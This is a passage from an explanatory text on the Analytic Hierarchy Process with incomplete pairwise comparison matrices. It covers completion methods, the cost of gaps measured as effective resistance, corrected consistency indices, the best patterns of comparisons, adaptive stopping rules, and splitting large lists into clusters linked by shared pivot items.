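Bozóki and colleagues showed why a best value exists when the graph is connected. For any closed route of k steps through the matrix, λmax is at least the k-th root of the product of the entries along it. Let x be the missing comparison of item 1 with item 4. The route from 1 to 4 to 2 and back to 1 has the product x × 1/5 × 1/3 = x/15, so λmax is at least the cube root of x/15. By the reverse route, λmax is also at least the cube root of 15/x. Very large and very small values of x both make λmax large, so the minimum must be somewhere in between. On a logarithmic scale, λmax is a convex function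 of the missing values, so any local minimum that a search finds is also the global minimum.

Their algorithm improves the value for one missing comparison at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the values settle. They tested it on Saaty's example of buying a house, with 12 of the 28 comparisons among eight criteria missing. The values settled to four decimal places after 19 rounds and differ by at most about 16 percent from those implied by the incomplete geometric mean method. One of the calculated values was 9.9, which the person could not have given on the 1-to-9 scale.

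Csató, Ágoston and Bozóki (2022) proved in *On the coincidence of optimal completions for small pairwise comparison matrices* that minimizing λmax and minimizing squared errors in logarithms always give the same values for the missing comparisons when there are at most four items. Harker's auxiliary matrix also gives the same result in the square example.

The methods can disagree when there are five or more items. Csató and colleagues give a five-item matrix in which only the comparison of the fifth item with the first is missing. The estimate of this ratio is 5.9 with the geometric mean method, 5.6 with the λmax method and about 5.3 with Harker's auxiliary matrix. A person answering in whole numbers could hardly express such differences. The geometric mean method requires solving only a set of linear equations, and its precision is also easy to calculate.

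### How much precision do the gaps cost?

Suppose the logarithm of each answer is the true value plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. The equations of the incomplete geometric mean method can be written as Lx = b. The matrix L has the numbers d_i on its diagonal, −1 for each judged pair and 0 for each gap, and b_i is the sum of the logarithms in row i. An error in the comparison of i with j raises b_i and lowers b_j by the same amount, so the covariance matrix of b is σ²L. The estimates are x = L⁺b, where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which L doesn't have. Their covariance matrix is therefore σ²L⁺LL⁺ = σ²L⁺, and the variance of an estimated log-ratio is:

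Var(x_i − x_j) = σ² × R_ij, where R_ij = L⁺_ii + L⁺_jj − 2L⁺_ij

R_ij is the effective resistance between the two items. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek explain the name: it equals the electrical resistance between the two points if every line of the comparison graph is a resistor of one ohm. Two rules from elementary physics carry over to judgements:

- **In a chain, resistances add up.** If the only link between two items is a route of three comparisons, the three errors accumulate and the variance is 3σ².
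- **Side by side, their reciprocals add up.** Two separate routes with resistances of 2 and 2 together have a resistance of 1, just as averaging two equally uncertain estimates halves the variance.

With a full matrix, any two items have one direct comparison, with a resistance of 1, and n − 2 routes through a third item, each with a resistance of 2. Comparisons among the third items carry no current because these items are all at the same voltage. The reciprocals of the resistances add up to 1 + (n − 2)/2 = n/2, so the effective resistance is 2/n.

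Suppose a person compares every item with a single reference item and makes no other comparisons. The resistance between the reference and any other item is 1. Two other items are connected only through the reference, so the resistance between them is 2, however many items there are.

For seven items, the two designs compare as follows. The last two rows assume that each answer is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5:

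| | All pairs | One reference item |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 21 | 6 |
| Variance, two outer items | 0.29σ² | 2σ² |
| Variance, reference and outer item | 0.29σ² | σ² |
| Typical error, two outer items | factor of 1.24 | factor of 1.77 |
| Typical error, reference and outer item | factor of 1.24 | factor of 1.50 |

Leaving out 15 of the 21 comparisons makes the variance of the estimated log ratio between two outer items seven times as large, and its typical error √7 ≈ 2.6 times as large. An error by a factor of 1.77 won't usually reverse the order of two items whose true ratio is 3, but if the true ratio is 1.2, the order from six comparisons is little better than a guess.

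The missing comparisons in the square example increase resistance less. The resistance between items 1 and 4 rises from 1/2 to 1, because two routes of two comparisons each still connect them. Between neighbours on the square, it rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, equally large on average and free of systematic bias. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek add that the choice of comparisons must not depend on the answers. If software picks each question based on earlier answers, the formula no longer describes how the estimates vary from one set of answers to another.

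Assuming equal errors probably overstates the harm done by gaps when people choose which comparisons to skip, because someone who skips the questions they can't answer leaves out the least reliable judgements. A shorter questionnaire may also keep people attentive, which lowers σ for the remaining answers. But gaps make σ harder to estimate. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek divide the sum of squared errors by the number of surplus comparisons, which extends the geometric consistency index to incomplete matrices. In the square example, this method gives an estimated typical error of a factor of 1.12, compared with 1.35 for the full matrix. The smaller figure is based on a single surplus comparison, and the gaps happened to remove the answer of 7, which had caused much of the inconsistency.

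### Why the ordinary consistency test becomes too lenient

The consistency ratio (CR) of an incomplete matrix uses the λmax of its best completion, which fills the gaps with the values that make the person look as consistent as possible. But the random index (RI) in its denominator comes from full matrices, so the ratio is too low, and it gets lower as the number of gaps grows. If the comparisons form a spanning tree, the ratio is always zero, even if the person answered at random.

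Ágoston and Csató give an example with four items. Someone rates items 1 and 2 equal, items 2 and 3 equal, and items 3 and 4 equal. These ratings imply that items 1 and 4 are equal, but the person rates item 1 four times as high as item 4. The other two comparisons are missing. The best completion has a consistency index of 0.040, and dividing this by the usual RI of 0.884 gives a CR of 0.05. The answers pass the consistency test, although the only cross-check in the matrix is off by a factor of four.

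Ágoston and Csató corrected the test by simulating RI again for each combination of n items and m missing pairs, using the best completion of each random matrix. In the example, the corrected RI is 0.306, which gives a CR of 0.13, so the answers fail the test.

The corrected index falls almost in a straight line as the number of gaps grows, which gives a simple approximation:

RI(n, m) ≈ [1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2))] × RI(n)

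A full matrix has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 surplus comparisons, so the expression in brackets is the share of them that remains. For six items, the approximation compares with the simulated values as follows:

| Missing pairs | Surplus comparisons left | RI, simulated | RI, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.249 | 1.249 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.007 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.758 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
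| 8 | 2 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.161 | 0.125 |

The approximation is slightly too low because Ágoston and Csató restricted the values for missing comparisons to between 1/9 and 9. Some random answers would need more extreme values to become consistent.

With the corrected index, software can check consistency while a person is still answering. Ágoston and Csató demonstrate this with the matrix of six summer houses, which passes the consistency check when complete. With the ordinary RI, the CR stays below 0.1 throughout. With the corrected index, it jumps after the seventh answer, in which the participant rated house 2 seven times as good as house 4.

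In earlier answers, the participant had rated house 1 twice as good as house 2 and seven times as good as house 5. House 5 was three times as good as house 6, which was three times as good as house 4. Together these answers imply that house 2 is 1/2 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 31.5 times as good as house 4. The direct answer of 7 is lower by a factor of 4.5.

Ágoston and Csató conclude that the seventh answer is worth reconsidering, but the remaining eight answers suggest that the mistake was in the fifth. In the geometric mean priorities from the full matrix, house 2 is 6.5 times as good as house 4, close to the participant's 7. House 5 is only 1.2 times as good as house 6, where the participant had said 3 in the fifth answer. A warning during the questionnaire shows when a contradiction appears, but any answer in the loop may have caused it. Software that asks people to change only their latest answer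 could replace a good judgement with a bad one.

### The position of the gaps

The corrected index assumes that the gaps are randomly placed. Ágoston and Csató later found that the position of the gaps also matters. For four items with two gaps, the RI is 0.265 if the missing pairs share no item, as in the square, and 0.317 if they share one. The 0.306 in their earlier table is an average over both patterns.

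The square has a lower RI because it has no complete triad, meaning one in which the person made all three comparisons, while the other pattern always has one. Filling the gaps with good values can reduce the inconsistency of a triad with a missing comparison, but not that of a complete triad. More generally, RI tends to be lowest when every item appears in about the same number of comparisons.

Using the average RI instead of the RI for the pattern of missing comparisons can change whether answers pass the consistency check. In one of Ágoston and Csató's examples, three answers imply that item 1 is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 times as important as item 4, but the direct answer is 5. The consistency index is 0.028, which gives a CR of 0.093 with the average RI and 0.107 with the RI for this pattern, on either side of the 0.1 limit. The result changes for only 1,156 of the 83,521 possible sets of answers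 for the square, or 1.4 percent. The choice of RI matters more when many comparisons are missing. With five items and five missing pairs, the RI ranges from 0.172 to 0.226 depending on the pattern. The choice also matters when everyone in a survey answers the same selection of questions, because the average RI then shifts everyone's CR in the same direction.

### Priorities that contradict a direct answer

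Gaps can also make the standard methods rank two items against the person's own judgement, even when the answers contain no cycle. Csató and Bozóki describe an example with seven items and 11 comparisons. In each comparison the person prefers one item to the other, always by the same factor, α:

| Item | Preferred to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | 6, 7 |

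The answers rank the items without contradiction, and item 1 is preferred to all three of its rivals, including item 2. Yet the incomplete geometric mean method ranks item 2 first. If α is 3, item 2's priority is about 5 percent higher than item 1's.

Item 1's priority is lowered because two of the three items it was compared with are the weakest. The chain of comparisons from item 1 through items 2, 3, 4 and 5 to item 6 implies that item 1 is α⁵ times as good as item 6, or 243 times if α is 3. The direct comparison gives a ratio of only 3, so the method treats it as evidence that item 1 is weaker than the chain suggests. Item 2 was preferred by the same factor over stronger items.

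The λmax method can fail in the same way. In an example with eight items, the person judged item 1 better than item 6, and these are the top two items. If α, the number that stands for "better", is 3, the method contradicts that judgement by giving them priorities of 0.240 and 0.244, but if α is 4, the priorities are 0.283 and 0.266. If the person meant that item 1 is exactly three times as good as item 6, the reversal is a defensible compromise between conflicting ratios. But if 3 is only a code for a preference, as in NASA's comparisons of space station capabilities, the person never stated a ratio and nothing in the answers justifies the reversal.

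In *A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries*, Ágoston and Csató (2023) propose lexicographic completion, which fills the gaps by first making the worst triad as consistent as possible, then the second worst, and so on. In their example, the person rates item 1 twice as high as item 2, item 2 equal to item 3, item 3 equal to item 4, and item 2 eight times as high as item 4. The triad of items 2, 3 and 4 is off by a factor of 8, whatever values fill the gaps. Setting item 1 at four times item 3 and eight times item 4 leaves each of the other three triads off by a factor of 2, the best possible result.

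After taking logarithms, each step is a linear programme, a standard type of optimization problem. There are at most as many steps as triads, so at most 35 for seven items. As before, the result is unique if the graph is connected.

Csató (2023) proved in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* that lexicographic completion prevents these reversals when the answers contain no cycle and all have the same strength, α. The argument compares it with another completion, which fills each gap with α if a chain of preferences leads from one item to the other and with 1 otherwise. No triad in that matrix is off by more than a factor of α. Lexicographic completion makes the worst triad as consistent as possible, so none of its triads can be off by more than a factor of α either.

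Suppose the person prefers item i to item j, but the completed matrix rates i lower than j against some third item k. Then going from i to k through j would give a value more than α times the direct entry, which the previous step ruled out. So i does at least as well as j against every other item, and it is also preferred to j in their direct comparison. Both the eigenvector and the geometric mean method therefore give i the higher priority.

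The proof doesn't cover answers of different strengths, which are the normal case in AHP, and Csató leaves that extension to future research. It is also unclear how well the method protects against careless answers, since it gives priority to the worst triads, where one bad judgement has the most influence. In *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency*, Furtado and Johnson (2025) studied when the gaps can be filled without making the worst triad any worse. This is always possible if the comparison graph is chordal, meaning that in every loop of four or more comparisons, two items that aren't neighbours in the loop have also been compared directly. The square has no such extra comparison. It contains no complete triads, so none are inconsistent, but because its two routes give 15 and 12, every way of filling the gaps creates at least one inconsistent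 triad.

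## How many comparisons can be left out, and which ones?

The methods for incomplete matrices work with any set of comparisons that links all the items. For seven items, a person can therefore make anywhere from 6 to 21 comparisons, and there are many ways to choose them. Studies of how many are enough seem to disagree, partly because they use different criteria.

### Three yardsticks

Some studies measure how close the priorities from a shorter set are to those from the complete matrix. Researchers can do this for any decision because it needs no outside facts. But this method assumes the complete matrix is correct, so it can never show that a shorter set is more accurate. Other studies compare the priorities with true values, such as distances or areas, and can show this. A third group counts how often the shorter set ranks the best option first, and ignores errors further down the list.

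The first two yardsticks lead to the same choice of comparisons if all answers have independent errors of the same typical size. The geometric mean of the complete matrix is then the most precise unbiased estimate, and its error is uncorrelated with its distance from an estimate based on fewer answers, so the variances of the two add up to the variance of the estimate based on fewer answers. For example, if a person compares seven items only with one reference item, the estimated log-ratio of two other items has a variance of 2σ² around the true value. Of this, 0.29σ² comes from the complete matrix's own error and 1.71σ² from the distance to the complete matrix. The 0.29σ² is the same whichever comparisons the person leaves out.

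This no longer holds if people answer some questions less carefully than others. A shorter set of comparisons may then give results far from those of the complete matrix because its results are closer to the truth.

### Five colours and eighteen cities

Two experiments used tasks with known true values and reached opposite results. In *Starting rules for incomplete comparisons in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Wedley, Schoner and Tang (1993) had 144 business students estimate how much of a rectangular picture each of five colours covered. They examined six ways of choosing the first four comparisons. Three used the smallest, middle or largest colour as a common reference, two used the first or last colour in the list, and one compared each colour with the next.

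Starting with the smallest colour gave significantly more accurate priorities than starting with any other. Wedley adds that these four comparisons were also more accurate than the full set of ten.

In the later experiment on distances from Singapore, all 28 comparisons among eight cities gave more accurate priorities than the first 11, or than any set of seven with a single reference city. The 42 students judged 18 cities in three overlapping sets of eight. They could spin a globe marked with the cities but could not measure distances with a string. The program began each set with the seven comparisons that involved the farthest city, and usually recorded interim priorities after 11 comparisons.

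The last 17 comparisons improved the typical priority by only about 0.003, or 2.8 percent, and Wedley asks whether that justified more than nine minutes of a student's time. With eight cities the average priority is 0.125, so a change of 0.003 matters only if two items are almost tied. The first four comparisons beyond the minimum achieved even less, with a slight improvement on the best sets of seven that wasn't statistically significant.

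### Why the smallest item won only once

If all answers were equally good, four comparisons should have lost clearly to ten. It is possible to work out how much better the comparisons with the smallest colour must have been. Let s² be the error variance of a comparison with the reference item and t² that of any other comparison. Averaged over all pairs of items, the variance of an estimated log-ratio is:

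- 2(n − 1)s²/n when people make only the n − 1 comparisons with the reference item
- 2/n times the average error variance of all the answers when they complete the matrix

The first figure is smaller only if t² is more than (n + 1)s². With five colours, the typical error of the other comparisons would have to be more than √6 ≈ 2.4 times that of comparisons with the smallest colour. With eight cities, the ratio would have to be more than three. The smaller set therefore had a better chance in the colour experiment, but its comparisons still had to be much more accurate than the others.

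Wedley, Schoner and Tang thought that people might find it easier to express a larger item as a multiple of a smaller one, and that comparisons with the smallest item give the greatest differences in size. Rounding on the 1-to-9 scale may be another reason to use the smallest item, because comparisons with it have larger ratios, which rounding distorts less. If the true ratio is 1.5, a person limited to whole numbers must answer 1 or 2, which is wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 1.33. If the true ratio is 6.5, answers of 6 and 7 are both within about 8 percent.

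However, Bernasconi and colleagues found that people also tend to understate large ratios, which works against using the smallest item as the reference. Whether this outweighs the smallest item's advantages may depend on the task. In Singapore, the closest city was no better as a reference than the median one, although both were better than the farthest. Wedley extracted the comparisons with the closest city from completed matrices, and no student had started with that city, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people begin with the smallest item. The students didn't rank the items first in either experiment, although he recommends doing so.

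These results support choosing a small or middling item as the reference if people will make only the minimum number of comparisons, but they don't support limiting people to that minimum. The minimum did better than the complete set in one experiment but worse in the other and in Saaty's test with the air traveller.

### How quickly the benefit of extra comparisons falls

For any linked set of m comparisons, there is a simple rule for the average precision of the geometric mean method. Fitting priorities to the answers leaves n − 1 ratios free to vary, and each absorbs one answer's worth of error. The variances of the fitted log-ratios for the m judged pairs therefore add up to (n − 1)σ², and their average is:

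σ² × (n − 1)/m

Doubling the number of comparisons halves this variance, so each further comparison helps less than the one before. Suppose there are 15 items and each answer is typically off by a factor of 1.5. With 30 comparisons, the estimated ratio between two items the person compared directly is typically off by a factor of 1.32. With 45 it is off by 1.25, and with all 105 by 1.16. Going from 30 to 45 comparisons reduces the error almost as much as going from 45 to 105. Estimates for pairs the person did not compare directly are less certain, especially when few pairs were compared.

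In an early simulation study, *A Monte Carlo investigation of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices in AHP*, Carmone, Kara and Zanakis (1997) tested how many comparisons people could skip. They were concerned that long interviews overload respondents, a familiar problem in marketing research. They generated matrices with a known structure, deleted comparisons in various ways and recalculated the priorities. According to Wedley, the matrices had 10, 15 or 20 items, and about 57 percent of the redundant comparisons could be deleted before the priorities differed significantly from those of the full matrix. Even more could be deleted if the comparisons with large ratios were kept.

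The percentage applies only to the comparisons beyond the minimum. For 15 items, 91 of the 105 comparisons are redundant, and removing 57 percent of those 91 leaves about 53 comparisons in total. For ten items, about 24 of 45 remain.

The shorter set can be less precise even when a simulation finds no significant difference. By the formula above, going from 105 comparisons to 53 doubles the average variance for judged pairs and raises the typical error from a factor of 1.16 to 1.23. That increase may be acceptable for most decisions, but whether it is statistically significant in a simulation depends partly on the number of matrices simulated. The 57 percent figure is therefore a rough guide for large matrices with moderate errors, and is of little use for matrices of five or six items.

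### The best patterns for up to six items

The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. Szádoczki and Bozóki (2025), in *Optimal sequences for pairwise comparisons*, tested every possible pattern for four, five and six items. A pattern is a comparison graph with unlabelled points, so comparing everything with item 1 is the same pattern as comparing everything with item 2. Six items have 112 connected patterns.

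For each pattern, they generated a million matrices at each of three levels of inconsistency, with median consistency ratios (CRs) of about 0.03, 0.065 and 0.1. To make each matrix, they started from random priorities, added errors to the ratios between them, and deleted the comparisons that the pattern leaves out. The best pattern was the one whose priorities came closest, on average, to those of the complete matrix.

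If a person makes only n − 1 comparisons among n items, the best pattern is a star, in which one item is compared with each of the others. With more comparisons, every item in the best patterns appears in about the same number of comparisons. The items also tend to fall into two groups, with comparisons only between the groups, as far as the number of comparisons allows.

Effective resistance, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section, gives the reason. For six items, the average over all 15 pairs works out as follows. The last column assumes that each answer is typically off by a factor of 1.5:

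| Comparisons | Pattern | Average variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chain | 2.33σ² | factor of 1.86 |
| 5 | Star | 1.67σ² | factor of 1.69 |
| 6 | Loop | 1.17σ² | factor of 1.55 |
| 9 | Two groups of three, all pairs between groups | 0.60σ² | factor of 1.37 |
| 15 | Complete | 0.33σ² | factor of 1.26 |

In a star, any two items are at most two comparisons apart. The ends of a chain are five comparisons apart, and errors accumulate along it. The loop needs one more comparison than the star and links every pair of items by two separate routes.

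The number of comparisons usually matters more than the pattern. With four items and the lowest level of inconsistency, the priorities match the complete matrix's order for 86.5 percent of pairs with the star and 86.0 percent with the chain. Adding a fourth comparison to form a loop raises the figure to 91 percent.

The star also has a practical drawback, because adding one comparison to it can't produce the loop, which is the best pattern for the next size. Szádoczki and Bozóki therefore recommend the star only if the person will certainly stop at n − 1. If people may abandon an online questionnaire at any point, they suggest a fixed order of questions that keeps the pattern at or near the best throughout. For six items A to F, the order is:

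1. A–D, A–E, B–D, B–F, C–E and C–F, in any order. These form a loop.
2. B–E, C–D and A–F. Every item in the group A, B, C has now met every item in the group D, E, F.
3. A–B, D–F, B–C, D–E, E–F and A–C, which fill in the comparisons within the groups.

The authors stress that they don't want to encourage people to answer fewer questions. Their results assume that the analyst can choose the comparisons, that the complete matrix is the standard, and that nobody knows anything about the items in advance. The last condition is hard to meet, since people usually have some idea of which options are good. When it isn't met, the choice of reference item in a star matters, as the experiments with colours and cities showed.

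Dividing the items into two groups has a drawback that the simulations don't measure. After nine comparisons in this order, the matrix contains no complete triad, so any contradiction involves at least four answers and is harder to trace. Bozóki, Szádoczki and Tekile (2020), in *Filling in pattern designs for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, had advised against such designs because items in the same group are never compared directly. Their preferred design for six items also has nine comparisons, but it forms two complete triads and pairs each item in one with an item in the other. Its average variance is 0.63σ², against 0.60σ² for the two-group pattern. An analyst who wants to discuss inconsistent answers with the person who gave them could reasonably accept the slightly higher variance to get the two triads.

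### Testing the patterns on real answers

Simulated errors may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental approach*, repeated the analysis with answers from 301 university students. The students compared six colours by how much they liked them, choosing among four phrases from "equally" to "much more", and also rated each colour from 0 to 10. They sat in the booths of a sensory laboratory and saw the colours on calibrated tablets.

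The researchers used these ratings to turn the phrases into numbers. The priorities came closest to the ratings under a conversion that set "much more" to only 2. They then deleted answers from each person's matrix in every possible pattern and compared the resulting priorities with those from all 15 answers.

The star was again the best pattern with five comparisons, and the loop with six. With more than six, the best pattern had ranked first or second in the simulations. The recommended order of questions was the same as in the simulations.

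This is good evidence that the patterns don't depend on an artificial distribution of errors. But it doesn't show that nine answers are as good as 15, because the researchers used the complete matrix as the standard. The experiment was partly motivated by the need to avoid tiring people's senses, but everyone answered all 15 questions before the researchers deleted any, so it couldn't show whether a shorter test gives better answers. The researchers could have used the 0-to-10 ratings as an outside check on the shorter sets, but they used them only to choose the scale.

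### About three comparisons per item

Testing every pattern becomes impractical beyond six items. Seven items have 853 connected patterns and nine have 261,080, so researchers have looked for rules of thumb. Several have settled on about three comparisons per item.

Bozóki, Szádoczki and Tekile searched for patterns in which every item has the same number of comparisons and a short chain of comparisons links any two items. For up to ten items, three comparisons per item are enough to link every pair in at most two steps. If the number of items is odd, one item needs a fourth comparison. Ten items require 15 of the 45 possible comparisons. For 20 items, 30 of the 190 possible comparisons are enough to link every pair in at most three steps, but linking them in at most two requires 50.

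Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2022), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices based on graphs with average degree approximately 3*, compared seven types of comparison pattern for five to ten items. Some used two reference items, each compared with everything else. These patterns worked best when the reference items were the two top-ranked items. Using the best and the worst, as the best–worst method does, worked about as well as picking two at random.

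The pattern that did best on most measures combined two randomly chosen spanning trees with no comparison in common, and it needed no advance knowledge. However, it used slightly more comparisons than the other patterns: 18 for ten items, against 17 for the pattern with two reference items and 15 for the pattern with exactly three comparisons per item. Szádoczki and Bozóki later pointed out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the number of comparisons.

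Effective resistance is a fairer way to judge two of these designs. For ten items, comparing each with two reference items takes 17 comparisons and gives an average variance of 0.82σ². The evenly spread pattern takes 15, three per item, and gives 0.73σ². All 45 comparisons would give 0.2σ², so three per item is a minimum for rough priorities and can't replace a full matrix when options are close.

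### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

A fixed pattern includes the weakest options in as many comparisons as the strongest. If people only want to know which option is best, they can save time by using their first answers to decide what to compare next.

Patrick Harker proposed a procedure in 1987 for choosing which comparison to make next. The person first makes n comparisons, n − 1 of which form a spanning tree. The software calculates the priorities and how sensitive they are to each missing comparison. The person then makes the comparison with the largest effect, and the software repeats the calculation.

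Harker's original rule has a technical flaw that makes its result depend on which item the question names first. The rule measures the effect of a small change in the answer itself. If A is four times as good as B, a change of 0.01 is a small proportion of 4 but a much larger proportion of 1/4, so the measured sensitivity differs by a factor of 16 between the two versions of the question. Measuring the change in the logarithm of the answer removes the problem. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested this corrected version alongside the original.

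Their own rule is simpler. After each answer, the software ranks the options again and asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been compared with. Once the leader has been compared with every other option, the software moves on to the second-ranked option. They reason that comparing two options directly reduces the uncertainty about that pair more than any other single question would. If the effective resistance between two options is R, comparing them directly lowers it to R/(1 + R), for example from 2 to 0.67.

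They illustrate the rule with Saaty's data on seven drinks. Six initial judgements put water first, at twice the consumption of coffee and soda. The rule next selects the comparison of water with tea, then with beer, and water is judged to be consumed three times as much as each. After these eight judgements, the estimated risk that water isn't really first has fallen from at most 35 percent to at most 5 percent, so the procedure can stop. The full set of 21 judgements also puts water first.

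For a larger test, they simulated 1,000 decisions for each combination of size and noise. In this table, the columns show how often each method found the truly best of 15 options when the typical error in an answer was a factor of 1.16, 1.35 or 1.65:

| Method | Comparisons | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 30 | 74.2% | 61.4% | 43.8% |
| Most precise for all priorities | 30 | 77.5% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
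| Harker's original rule | 30 | 77.7% | 61.9% | 49.6% |
| Harker's rule with logarithms | 30 | 82.4% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
| Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's rule | 30 | 82.1% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's rule | 45 | 85.9% | 75.2% | 65.2% |
| All comparisons | 105 | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

With 45 comparisons, their rule did about as well as the complete matrix at the two lower noise levels. The small lead of 85.9 over 85.5 percent could be due to chance. At the highest noise level, the rule scored 2.3 points lower than the complete matrix, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

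The second row shows why a method's precision across all the priorities should be judged separately from its success at finding the best option. This method chooses each comparison to maximize that precision, which is also the aim of the evenly spread patterns. Yet at the middle noise level it found the best option no more often than random questions did, because it used many comparisons on options that had no chance of winning.

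Reranking after every answer is most useful when there are many options and few questions. With 15 options and eight questions after the initial 15, it raised the success rate by 4.2 points compared with keeping the initial order. With seven options, it made almost no difference, and making 14 well-chosen comparisons instead of all 21 lowered the rate of finding the best option by at most 1.3 points.

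Neither the newer rule nor the corrected version of Harker's rule is clearly better overall. The newer rule is easier to explain to the person answering, who can see why the next question is about the option currently ranked first.

### When to stop asking

Harker suggested stopping when the person is satisfied with the weights, when a new answer changes them by less than a set amount, or when their order seems unlikely to change. The second rule can end the comparisons too early, because one answer may happen to agree with the current weights when the next would not.

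*Consistency prediction for incomplete AHP matrices* (Wedley, 1993) bases a stopping rule on the CR. It derives equations for five to ten items that predict the CR of the complete matrix from the answers so far. If the predicted value is above 0.2, the software presents more comparisons. If both the prediction and the upper end of its 95 percent range are low, the software shows the priorities and lets the person stop. In Wedley's example with five shapes, the prediction after six comparisons was 0.027, with an upper limit of 0.079.

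This rule checks whether the answers agree, but not whether there are enough of them to separate the options. All the students in Singapore met its conditions, usually after 11 comparisons, but their priorities still improved when they made the other 17.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek base their rule on the decision itself. For each rival, the software estimates the probability that it is better than the leader by more than a tolerance, which they set at 5 percent. It adds up these probabilities and stops when the total is 10 percent or less. For a rival j and a leader l, the probability is:

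F(−(x_l − x_j + δ)/(s√R_lj))

Here x_l and x_j are the estimated log-priorities, R_lj is the effective resistance between the two options, and δ is −log(0.95), or about 0.05. F is the cumulative Student t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the errors. The estimate of their typical size, s, combines the inconsistency in the answers with an initial assumption, because the first few answers contain almost no cross-checks. The recommended assumption is that answers are typically off by a factor of about 1.8, which comes from the usual limit for the geometric consistency index.

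Suppose the leader's priority is 1.3 times the rival's, the resistance between them is 0.5, and s is 0.3. With 30 comparisons of 15 options, the formula gives a probability of about 8 percent. One such rival keeps the total just under the 10 percent limit, but two would exceed it, and more comparisons would be needed. Adding the probabilities overstates the total risk when several rivals are close, so the rule is cautious in that respect.

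The procedure also stops after 2n questions beyond the initial n, whether or not the risk is low enough. These are the results for 15 options, with a maximum of 45 comparisons:

| Typical error in an answer | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of comparisons | 35 | 39 | 42 |
| Runs that met the 10 percent limit | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| Of these, runs that lost more than 5 percent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 9.5% |

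For 11 options, the error rates in the last row were 0.4, 1.8 and 7.6 percent, all below the promised 10 percent, though the margin of uncertainty at the highest noise level extends above it. These rates depend heavily on the initial assumption about errors. When the software assumed a typical error of a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.8, it stopped earlier, but at the highest noise level about 17 percent of the stopped runs lost more than the tolerance.

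A run that reaches the maximum has not met the limit, so the person gets a recommendation with no assurance that it is within 5 percent of the best. The software should therefore report why the run stopped. At the highest noise level, 72 percent of the runs with 15 options reached the maximum.

### What the simulations leave out

Even the highest noise level may be too low for many real preferences. In the Budapest experiment, the estimated typical error was a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 for summer houses, compared with 1.17 to 1.25 for map areas. The results for the two lower noise levels therefore apply mainly to questions of fact. For preferences, the loss from leaving out comparisons is probably closer to the figures in the last column, or larger.

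The main simulations also draw every error independently from the same distribution, from the first answer to the hundredth. This leaves out fatigue, which is the main reason for asking fewer questions. Szádoczki and colleagues cite survey research in which respondents preferred questionnaires of at most 20 minutes and gave poorer answers to longer ones. If answers also get worse in long AHP questionnaires, simulations that leave out fatigue make the complete matrix look better than it is.

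Fatigue would have to be considerable to reverse the result. Suppose a person answers 45 evenly spread comparisons of 15 options carefully, then becomes less careful in the other 60. The standard geometric mean gives every answer the same weight, so the last 60 make the priorities less accurate on average only if their typical error, in logarithms, is about twice that of the first 45. For example, an error factor of 1.35 would have to rise to nearly 1.8. Even then, a method that gave the later answers less weight could still use them to improve accuracy.

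Neither the Budapest nor the Singapore experiment found a decline of that size, but both used short or rewarded tasks. No experiment has measured how errors grow when a manager faces 105 comparisons under each of six criteria.

Some errors would also affect the methods differently. Under the adaptive rule, people compare the same leader with other items many times in a row, so they may anchor on their first answer about it. If they overrate the leader by the same factor in every comparison, their answers remain consistent and count as good evidence under the stopping rule. A star has the same weakness, since every priority depends on how the person judges one reference item. Evenly spread comparisons reduce this dependence on one item but are less efficient at finding the winner.

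Calvo Pascual and Mazurek acknowledge most of these limits. Rounding the simulated answers to Saaty's scale made every method less accurate, but their rule still did better than choosing questions at random. They call for an experiment that records people's time, accuracy and effort with the adaptive procedure and with a fixed list of questions. The experiment would have to stop some participants early, instead of deleting answers afterwards, to show whether a shorter questionnaire improves the answers that remain.

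## How are dozens or hundreds of items compared?

Leaving out comparisons works well for 10 or 15 items, but many decisions involve more. *A new parsimonious AHP methodology* (Abastante, Corrente and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 21 options and nine criteria. The options alone require 210 comparisons for each criterion, or 1,890 in total. One person would need 31.5 hours to make them at a minute each, or almost 19 hours at the 36 seconds per comparison that Wedley assumed.

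People can make fewer comparisons by dividing the items into small overlapping groups, or by comparing every item with only the best and the worst. They can also rate each item directly, with a grade or a number, and use comparisons only to decide how much each rating counts.

### Clusters linked by a shared item

In 1977 Saaty suggested dividing a long list into clusters of at most seven similar items, comparing the items within each cluster, and then comparing the clusters with each other. Ishizaka, in *Clusters and pivots for evaluating a large number of alternatives in AHP*, replaces the last step. Neighbouring clusters share one item, the pivot, which links their priorities. The procedure for one criterion is:

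1. Rank the items roughly from best to worst.
2. Compare the best item with the second, the third and so on, until the cluster has seven items or an answer reaches 9.
3. Make the last item the pivot. It closes this cluster and opens the next one, where step 2 starts again.
4. Complete the comparisons within each cluster and calculate its priorities.
5. Rescale each cluster so that the pivot has the same value in both clusters it belongs to.

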